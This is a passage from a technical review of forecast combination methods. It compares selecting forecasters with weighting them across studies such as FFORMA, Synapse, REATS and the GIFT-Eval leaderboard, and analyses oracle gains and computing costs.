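| Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble | 7 | 7 | 3.1 |

The first row comes closest to testing selection alone, because both methods weight forecasters by their errors in a recent window. Selecting forecasters before weighting them was significantly better on 14 of the 16 series. The new method compares much less favourably with the Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble than the average ranks suggest. Of the ten statistically significant differences, seven favoured the older method and three the new one.

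The results also depended heavily on how the method grouped the forecasters. The average rank was 9.2 without grouping and 11.7 with k-means, a common grouping method. The experiment does not isolate the value of the alarm, because the variant that reselected forecasters at regular intervals also skipped the initial selection by correlation. Saadallah and colleagues consider the method's main advantage over the Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble to be that it needs less computation. Twelve of the series come from sources that Cerqueira and colleagues had used, so the two studies overlap.

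### One decision per series in the M4 competition

The M4 forecasting competition used 100,000 series, ranging from yearly to hourly. Some of the yearly series have only 13 observations, too few to show which forecaster has been doing well. Two related methods solve this by learning from other series.

The first, FFORMS, predicts which forecasting method will be best for a series. The second, FFORMA, predicts a weight for every method, and it came second in the competition. Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) describe both in *FFORMPP*. Each starts by hiding the last part of many training series, forecasting it with every method in the pool and recording the errors. It also measures features of each series, such as trend strength, seasonality and irregularity. FFORMS trains a random forest on these features, while FFORMA uses boosted decision trees.

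Both methods adapt to each series but not to changes over time. They compute the features once and use the same choice or weights for the whole forecast, which can cover 48 hourly steps. If a forecasting model starts to fail, the choice or weights stay the same until new data change the features. The competition required one set of forecasts per series, so it could not test whether a method adapts to changing conditions.

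Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, state the aim as minimising the average loss of the weighted combination. The formula that Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, give for the training objective is

L̄ = Σₖ wₖLₖ,

where Lₖ is the loss of method k and the weights are a softmax of the scores from the trees. Training changes each score in proportion to −wₖ(Lₖ − L̄). With losses of 1, 2 and 4 and equal weights, L̄ is 2.33. The changes are then proportional to 0.44, 0.11 and −0.56, which raises the first two scores and lowers the third.

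As with Bayesian model averaging, an objective built from individual losses in principle favours putting all the weight on one method. Limiting training, for example by stopping it early, can keep the weights spread out.

Cawood and van Zyl used this to compare weighting and selection directly. Their pool had four statistical methods and ES-RNN, the combination of exponential smoothing and a neural network that won M4. They trained the FFORMA learner, then either blended all five forecasts with its weights or used only the forecast with the largest weight. The table gives an error measure on which a simple benchmark scores 1:

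| Series | FFORMA weights | Largest weight only | Plain average | ES-RNN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.732 | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| Quarterly | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Monthly | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Weekly | 0.725 | 0.740 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Daily | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 1.046 |
| Hourly | 0.415 | 0.427 | 0.847 | 0.440 |

Weighting had a lower average error than selection at every frequency, by 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. Cawood and van Zyl conclude that averaging is more robust than selection. But across the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, the plain average scored 0.847, selection 0.798 and weighting 0.788. Selection therefore achieved about five-sixths of weighting's improvement over the plain average, so most of the benefit came from learning which methods suit a series rather than from blending them.

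With this pool, both learned rules could easily beat the plain average. ES-RNN was the best single method at five of the six frequencies, while one of the others scored 1.556 on the hourly series. The learners also trained on nine-tenths of the M4 series and forecast the remaining tenth, so their training data included the outcomes of many similar series. Neither rule gained much on the daily series, where the five methods were about equally accurate. Talagala and colleagues note that the daily series are also very similar to one another because some share the same underlying data.

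Talagala and colleagues tested a third approach, which ranks every method by its predicted error. Using only the top-ranked method was less accurate than FFORMS, but taking the median of the top four forecasts was more accurate. This median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so it leaves out the highest and lowest. The top four also did better than the top two or the top ten, and about as well as the top six or eight. The comparison with a single method slightly favours the group of four, because its size was chosen using results on the M4 series themselves.

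### Weighting pretrained models without new outcomes

GIFT-Eval is a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models. It has 97 configurations, each combining a dataset, a sampling frequency and a forecast length. Its main error measure divides a forecast's mean absolute error by that of a simple seasonal forecast on the earlier data.

*SYNAPSE* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines six pretrained models on this benchmark. At every step, it gives each model a weight inversely proportional to its recent error. It then draws 1,500 samples from the models' predicted distributions, taking more from models with larger weights, and pools them to form the combined distribution.

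No outcomes arrive while a method is issuing a forecast that covers many steps, so Synapse treats the median of its own combined forecast as if it were the outcome. It scores the six models against that value, drops the oldest entry from its record of errors and computes new weights for the next step.

This favours models that agree with the majority, so a forecaster that is useful because it disagrees with the rest would lose weight. Suppose three forecasters predict exactly 10, 12 and 20, with weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The median of the pooled samples is 10, so the first forecaster has an error of 0 and the third an error of 10. If the true outcome is 20, the weights have moved in the wrong direction. Das and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

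| Method | Scaled error |
|---|---|
| Synapse | 0.719 |
| Best single model, Moirai 2 | 0.728 |
| Same pooling of samples, equal weights | 0.738 |
| Median of the six forecasts | 0.762 |
| Mean of the six forecasts | 0.771 |

Synapse's changing weights reduced the error by 2.6 per cent compared with equal weights. Its lead over the median of the six forecasts is larger, but more than half of that lead comes from pooling samples instead of taking medians. Synapse beat Moirai 2, the best of the six models, by 1.2 per cent, but the best model could be identified only from the results.

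Both gains were uneven. Moirai 2 was slightly better than Synapse on short forecasts (0.695 against 0.700), but Synapse was better than the best single model on long ones (0.756 against 0.785). Changing the weights reduced the error by 6.4 per cent on data from websites and cloud computing, but made almost no difference on sales data and slightly increased the error on data from nature.

### Why a large oracle gain proves little

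Das and colleagues also calculated the error of an oracle selector that chooses among the six models at each step. The oracle beat every individual model by a wide margin. In transport, web and cloud data it switched models at about half of all steps, and it often chose models that were poor overall. Das and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasters need to adapt at every step.

An oracle can have a very low error even when there is nothing for a real selector to learn. Suppose six forecasters make independent errors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Every forecaster has a mean absolute error of 0.5, and so does any real selector, because no information available in advance indicates which forecaster will be closest. But the smallest of the six absolute errors averages 1/7, or about 0.14, so the oracle appears to offer a 71 per cent improvement.

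| Forecasters in the pool | Real selector | Plain average | Oracle selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The oracle improves as the pool grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a forecast that is accurate by luck. In the pool of six, it would change forecasters at five out of six steps, so its frequent switching is not evidence that a real selector should switch. The plain average achieves most of the apparent gain without selecting a forecaster.

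Real forecasters differ in accuracy from case to case, so some of an oracle's advantage may be predictable. Comparing a rule's ranking with the oracle's choices can test this. The model that Synapse ranked first was the oracle's choice at 23.5 per cent of steps, against 16.7 per cent for a random guess among six. The oracle's choice was among Synapse's top three 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Synapse's scores therefore provide some information about which model will be best, but not much.

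The match rate counts a nearly optimal choice as a complete miss, so a selector could rarely match the oracle and still have a low error. The direct test is to measure the error of the selected model's forecasts, but the main comparisons in Das and colleagues do not include this.

They also ranked the models by how close each was to the median of the six forecasts. The top model in that ranking matched the oracle only 10.7 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. This can happen when all six models miss in the same direction. If the outcome is above every forecast, for example, the highest forecast is the most accurate, not the one nearest the median.

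*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) likewise identifies limited evidence about the target series as a practical obstacle to judging a model's suitability. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) tested whether structural features of a series, such as several overlapping seasonal patterns, could help. For each held-out group of datasets, it recommended three models and counted a success if the best model was among them, so even a success left three models to choose from or combine. Using the features raised the success rate modestly, but no single feature or error measure was enough for reliable selection.

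### Weights from a language model

*REATS* uses a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to weight four forecasters. The model draws on the three most similar series in the training data, writes out its reasoning, and then assigns each forecaster a percentage. In training, it first learns to imitate the weights that would have been best in hindsight and is then rewarded for weights that lower the forecast error.

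*REATS* reports results on eight datasets, covering electricity, weather, traffic and exchange rates, for a pool of pretrained models and a pool of smaller models trained on each dataset. The table gives the average of the eight mean squared errors:

| Method | Pretrained models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| REATS | 0.138 | 0.108 |
| Best single model for each dataset, in hindsight | 0.157 | 0.163 |
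| Best fixed weights from earlier data | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| Neural network that sets the weights | 0.160 | 0.177 |
| Best general-purpose language model, without extra training | 0.159 | 0.171 |
| Plain average | 0.190 | 0.317 |

The main comparison does not include a rule that picks one model for each case. As a rough substitute, the second row of the table gives the lowest of the four models' errors on each dataset, averaged across datasets. In the pretrained pool, this hindsight choice has slightly less error than the fixed weights, and REATS has 12 per cent less error than the hindsight choice.

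In the pool of smaller models the gap is 34 per cent, but it falls to 2.4 per cent without the weather data. On the weather data, the best single model has an error of 0.437, the plain average 0.193 and REATS 0.021, so the models' errors must strongly offset one another. A selector that chose a different model for each case could do better than the single model chosen in hindsight, so the figures do not show that weighting beats every kind of selection.

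Before the reward stage of training, removing the examples of similar series raised the average error in the pool of smaller models from 0.121 to 0.142, while removing the written reasoning raised it to 0.132. A language model trained on the smaller models also worked with four pretrained models it had never seen, with an average error of 0.144, compared with 0.156 for the best fixed weights. On the traffic data, however, its error was 0.141, compared with 0.084 for fixed weights.

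### Selection and blending on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard

The strongest GIFT-Eval entries in 2026 combine models in different ways. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes an ensemble that ranked first when the paper appeared in May. It learns separate weights for 20 groups of configurations, sorted by sampling frequency and forecast length. The weight was spread across several models rather than concentrated on one. On average, the paper's own Toto models received 39 per cent, Chronos-2 received 32 per cent, and four other models shared the rest.

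*One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) ranks the models in a large collection by their estimated suitability for a given time series. It can then use the top model alone or average the forecasts of the top few.

Thierry and Rochet's *TW3Cast* (2026) describes their company's system, which comes closer to a selector. The system chooses a forecaster for each of the 97 configurations by testing candidates on the most recent part of the training data. It fixes nearly all of these choices before forecasting, so they vary by configuration but hardly at all over time.

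One part of the system, called the tournament, scores six pretrained models and normally uses the winner. If a blend of the pool's two largest model types comes within 5 per cent of the winner, the tournament uses the blend instead, because such a narrow win is usually noise. Thierry and Rochet compared it with other versions by their average rank among the entries on the public leaderboard in September 2026, where lower is better:

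| Version | All 97 configurations | The 27 that the full system leaves to the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the six models, used alone | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| Tournament everywhere | 38.0 | 19.8 |
| Full system | 19.4 | 19.7 |

Choosing a model by its recent results did worse overall than using one good model for every configuration. It did much better on 27 configurations, however, so its value varied widely between datasets.

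The full system adds versions of the models with further training on the benchmark's own data, so it doesn't cleanly test selection against weighting. On 22 configurations, though, it uses equally weighted blends of the original models alone. The full system's choice beat the tournament on 69 of the 70 configurations not left to the tournament, so the blends of original models must have won on at least 21 of the 22. Thierry and Rochet had used the training data to pick these configurations for blending, so the result doesn't show that blending would win everywhere. The median gain across the 70 configurations was also small, at 2 per cent.

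Thierry and Rochet also compared the full system with an oracle that picks the best of the six original models once for each configuration. This oracle has far fewer chances to benefit from luck than one that chooses at every step. The full system beat the oracle on 37 of the 97 configurations and was more than 10 per cent worse on 30. It can beat the oracle because blends and further training can produce better forecasts than any of the six models.

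## Computing cost

Whether a gain as small as TW3Cast's median of 2 per cent is worthwhile depends partly on how much computing it needs. A combined forecast has four costs:

- training the pool, along with any extra models that help set the weights
- running the members to get their forecasts
- scoring the members, for example by recording their errors or searching for similar past cases
- computing the weights and the weighted sum

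Training happens once or at intervals. The other three costs can recur with every forecast.

### Training and retraining

Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, measured how many seconds it took to train models and forecast with them on two retail sales datasets. On Walmart's daily sales, the two most accurate models took 15,417 and 44,429 seconds. Running both and taking a plain average of their forecasts took 59,846 seconds, the sum of the two times, because averaging needs only basic arithmetic. The average was no more accurate than the better model alone, with an error of 0.741 against 0.739.

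On weekly sales from online retailers, averaging the best two models cut the error from 1.554 to 1.478 and took 2.3 times as long as running the better model alone. Adding a random forest to an average of three models raised the time from 3,456 to 28,318 seconds and made the forecast slightly worse. Zanotti picked the models to average by their accuracy in the test period, so a forecaster choosing in advance could expect smaller gains.

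Retraining fortnightly instead of weekly cut computing time by about a third on the Walmart data and by nearly half on the other dataset. Even with no retraining for a year, the error in the ensembles' point forecasts rose by at most 3 per cent. Zanotti thinks this is because sales patterns in the two datasets were stable.

When conditions change, reweighting old models can replace some retraining, as it did for the French electricity forecasters trained on data up to 2018, but it may not replace all of it. On 33 long series, Cerqueira and colleagues found that the Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble ranked better when they retrained its forecasters and arbiters every 100 observations than when they left both unchanged.

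### Choosing before running

Selection reduces computation only if the rule chooses models before they run. Suppose six models take 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 10 units of computation to run. A rule that picks the two models with the lowest errors over the last ten periods needs every model's latest error, so all six must run every period. This takes 20 units, even though four of the forecasts go unused.

The rule could instead keep the same pair for ten periods and run the whole pool only in the tenth. If the pair costs 3, the average cost per period is (9 × 3 + 20)/10 = 4.7. In general, if the full pool costs C, the chosen models cost c and the rule rescores everyone every m periods, the average is

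c + (C − c)/m.

Rescoring every fifth period would take 6.4 units of computing, and rescoring every twentieth would take 3.85. The saving also depends on which models the rule picks. If it picks the two that need the most computing, which take 15 units together, rescoring every tenth period takes 15.5.

Some selectors can choose a method before running any of the candidates on the new case. FFORMS uses features of the series to pick a method, and then runs only that one. Selection by local competence can use errors stored from earlier cases. Of the eight competence measures that Moura and colleagues compared, seven use only each tree's predictions for the neighbours, which a system can store. The eighth, neighbour similarity, also uses each tree's current prediction, so all 100 trees must run before selection.

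### Stale scores and limited feedback

Information about a model's accuracy goes out of date while the model is idle. If the model that needs the most computation becomes the best one just after a rescoring, the rule in the example gets no new error from it for ten periods, and one new error is weak evidence. If the rule averages each model's last 20 errors, those errors cover 20 periods for a model that always runs, but almost 200 for a model that runs every tenth period. A fair comparison would use only the periods in which both models ran.

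On GIFT-Eval, *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* chooses the portfolios' models using data from before the first test window and keeps that choice for all later windows. This avoids rescoring the models for each window, but the choice stays the same even if another model becomes better.

If a selection rule never reruns idle models, one bad month could exclude a model permanently. To avoid this, the rule has to use some runs for exploration, which means running a model to measure its current accuracy. In the strictest version of this problem, the multi-armed bandit, the rule runs one model per period and uses its forecast, and only that model's loss can be measured.

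Hedge requires every model's loss, whereas a bandit version called Exp3 uses estimates based only on the chosen model's loss. Exp3 picks model k with probability pₖ, its softmax weight, then records that model's loss as ℓₖ/pₖ and every other model's loss as 0. If a model has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 0.4, its recorded loss is 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The recorded losses average 0.4, which is correct, but they are individually very noisy.

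This noise raises the bound on regret. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most (ln K)/η plus η/2 times the expected total of pₖ × (recorded loss)² over all models and rounds. Model k has a non-zero record only with probability pₖ, so its expected contribution per round is

pₖ × pₖ × (ℓₖ/pₖ)² = ℓₖ² ≤ 1.

The K models together contribute at most K per round, which gives

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

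With the best learning rate, the bound is √(2TK ln K). For six models and 1,000 periods it is 147, compared with 30 for Hedge when it uses every model's loss.

Forecasters usually face an easier problem than this, because a rule can run an idle model without using its forecast. Exploration then takes computing time but doesn't make the combined forecast worse. The rule can also run fast models more often. In the example, suppose the idle models take 1, 1, 5 and 10 units of computing time. Running the two fast ones every second period and the other two every tenth brings the average to 5.5 units per period. This is 0.8 more than under the original schedule, and the rule gets five times as many scores for the fast models.

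A forecaster can also run idle models on old data after the outcomes are known. Filling every gap in their forecast records takes as many runs as never leaving them idle, so this only moves the work to a time when computing demand is lower.

### Top-k gating

Some neural networks make this kind of selection internally. A mixture-of-experts network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a gating network that weights them. Time-MoE and Moirai-MoE are pretrained forecasting models of this type. *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (2026) distinguishes dense gates, which run every expert and add up their weighted outputs, from sparse gates, which run only the k experts with the highest scores.

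A sparse gate computes its scores from the input alone, so it can choose experts before running any of them. The input is a token, which in a forecasting model represents one or more values of the series. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that keeps the k largest scores, rescales them to add up to one and sets the rest to zero, so the other experts don't run. With 64 experts and k = 2, about 3 per cent of the experts run for each token.

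The saving for the whole network is smaller, because some parts run for every token. Mixtral, a language model, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token, or 28 per cent, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Memory use doesn't fall in the same way, since the next token may need a different expert. Irregular memory access also makes these models harder to run efficiently on graphics processors.

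A similar limited-feedback problem arises with sparse gates. During training, an expert that doesn't run for a token gets no update from it, so a few experts can end up processing most of the tokens. Developers therefore try to balance the load across experts.

Each expert in top-k gating is a component whose output feeds into later layers, rather than a complete forecaster, and it trains together with the gate. Top-k gating shows how selection can reduce computation, but its accuracy provides little evidence about how well selection works among complete forecasters.

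### One small model or several

In the study of small pretrained portfolios, selection and weighting both start by running all N models on a validation window. Selection then runs one model for the forecast, for a total of N + 1 runs. Weighting, done by greedy ensembling, keeps about 2.5 models on average, for a total of about N + 2.5 runs.

| Forecasts made with one choice | Selection, runs per forecast | Ensembling, runs per forecast |
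|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 2.56 |

With a portfolio of six models, ensembling takes only 21 per cent more computing than selection for a single forecast, but nearly 2.5 times as much when the choice is reused often. A plain average of all six would take six runs per forecast and need no validation, so it would take less computing than selection if the choice is used only once. However, equal weights were much less accurate, raising the error by 0.24 on a scale where a simple seasonal forecast scores 1.

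Ensembling was more accurate than selection in 14 of 16 comparisons across model sizes, error measures and ways of dividing the training data. The gains were at most 2 per cent, and the study concludes that they may not justify the extra computation needed to run an ensemble.

A forecaster could also spend that extra computing on one larger model. The next table uses the study's formula for the number of operations in a run and assumes frequent reuse. Each portfolio contains one general model and five that specialise in different sampling frequencies. The errors are relative to a single general model with 1 million parameters:

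| Method and model size | Billions of operations per forecast | Point error | Quantile error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 1 million parameters | 0.44 | 0.910 | 0.926 |
| Selection, 2 million | 0.36 | 0.899 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble, 2 million | 0.89 | 0.884 | 0.898 |
| Selection, 4 million | 0.75 | 0.887 | 0.880 |
| Ensemble, 4 million | 1.89 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Selection, 9 million | 1.74 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

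At the lowest computing budget, selecting one larger model is more accurate and takes less computation than combining smaller ones. At the highest budget, the ensemble is more accurate but takes slightly more computation. Results for the middle pair are mixed. The study trained only one set of specialists for each size, so differences of 1 or 2 per cent may partly reflect luck in training.

The specialists themselves take little computing to train. The study trains one general model for 200,000 steps, then adjusts a copy for each specialist with 1,000 more. By the study's formula, this is a 4.9-fold saving over training five specialists from scratch. The saving reaches the study's reported figure of about tenfold only with ten or eleven specialists. The shortcut didn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

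A forecaster who knows that a series is hourly can choose the hourly specialist directly and avoid the validation runs. Adapting one general model to the new data with 1,000 training steps gave strong accuracy but took nearly ten times as much computing as running models without adapting them.

### When scoring is the main expense

When a pool has many small models, scoring them can take more computing time than running them. The Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble scores its models with 50 arbiters, each a random forest. Cerqueira and colleagues found that it was slower on all 62 series than a plain average of the best recent half of the same pool, mostly because the arbiters took time to train and run. It was also slower than every other combining method they tested.

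The arbiters don't reduce the number of forecasters that must run, because the method first ranks all 50 by their latest errors. The plain average of the best half was usually about as accurate, so the extra computing often improved accuracy very little. Cerqueira and colleagues call the amount of computing the method's main limitation. They suggest replacing the 50 arbiters with one model that predicts all 50 errors, though this could be unwieldy for a large pool.

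Constructive aggregation has a smaller overhead. In *Constructive Aggregation and Its Application to Forecasting with Dynamic Ensembles*, Cerqueira, Pinto and colleagues (2018) look for groups of models that stay at the top of the ranking for 30 consecutive observations. They combine the forecasts within each group, then combine the resulting group forecasts. Each model needs to run only once per forecast, even if it belongs to several groups.

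In tests with 15 models on 30 series, finding and using groups of models added an average of about 30 seconds per series when the last step was a plain average. Grouping made most of the tested combining methods more accurate on most series. The search covers groups of every size below the full pool, so the added time could be longer with more models.

### Cheap weights and simulated weights

Discounting past scores takes very little computing. For each model and forgetting factor, the update multiplies the old total by the factor and adds the latest score. With 2,048 models and 12 forgetting factors, there are 24,576 updates per period, followed by a softmax. Bernaciak and Griffin note that their layered method needs only simple arithmetic, so they could use it on all 2,048 exchange-rate models.

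Bayesian predictive synthesis requires much more computation. It treats the members' forecasts as inputs to a regression with changing coefficients, which it estimates by drawing thousands of random samples. Bernaciak and Griffin used 5,000 draws with a warm-up of 3,000. Because of the computation required, they ran this method only once on their simulated series, but ran the others ten times, and they tested it only on the smaller pool of 32 exchange-rate models.

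The extra computing did not reliably improve accuracy. On the simulated series, the synthesis had a mean log score of −0.73, well below the −0.42 of two-layer averaging. It did best on US inflation, where the pool had only four models.

Other ways of setting weights can also require a lot of computation. Elliott and Liao's search over subsets has 255 options with eight forecasters and more than a million with 20. The language model in *REATS* needs about 3.4 billion operations for each token it generates, using the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. That is more than it takes to run four of the 4-million-parameter forecasters in the table above.

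### Compressing an ensemble into one model

A forecaster can avoid the recurring computation by training one model to imitate the whole ensemble. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination*, tested this on 90 series with a pool of 30 models. They trained the pool and recorded the ensemble's predictions on the training data. They then trained a "student" model to reproduce those predictions from the same inputs, after which only the student had to run.

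On average, the student model took less than 8 per cent of the prediction time and less than 1 per cent of the storage needed for a plain average of the 30 models. The saving over a dynamic rule should be larger, because a dynamic rule also has to update its weights, but this was not measured. Training takes more computation, because the student is trained in addition to the full pool.

The student models lost little accuracy. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues treated differences of less than 1 per cent as a draw. The student that learned from the plain average had about a 30 per cent chance of beating that average, a 20 per cent chance of doing worse and a 50 per cent chance of a draw. The student with the best average rank had learned from stacking, but in direct comparisons the best dynamic ensembles, including the arbitrated one, were more likely to beat it than to lose to it.

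Compression also removes the ability to adapt the weights. The student's forecasts depend on the latest values of the series, but not on which of the 30 models has recently been accurate. If conditions change, someone has to retrain the student. The tests covered only the stretch immediately after each training period, and Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues leave the effect of changing conditions to future work.

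### Do dynamic methods need more computing?

Jiang and colleagues write that dynamic methods "typically require more computational resources" than static ensembles, without saying which cost they mean. The answer differs by cost. The table compares several methods with a plain average of the same pool:

| Method | Training | Running | Scoring and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from discounted errors | Same | Same | Slightly more |
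| Selection from everyone's latest errors | Same | Same | Slightly more |
| Bayesian predictive synthesis | Same | Same | Much more |
| Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble | More | Same | Much more |
| Selection before running, with occasional rescoring | Same | Less | Slightly more |

In every row of the table, a dynamic method takes more computation than the plain average for scoring and weighting, though the difference can be tiny. It takes more for training only when it needs extra models. Running it takes the same amount or less.

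The comparison changes if the static alternative is a single model chosen once. In the six-model example, that model needs between 1 and 10 units of computation per period, while dynamic weighting needs 20. Choosing in advance which models to run can save a lot when the pool is made up of large pretrained models, since running them is likely to be the main recurring computation, but simpler scoring may save more for a pool of small regressions.
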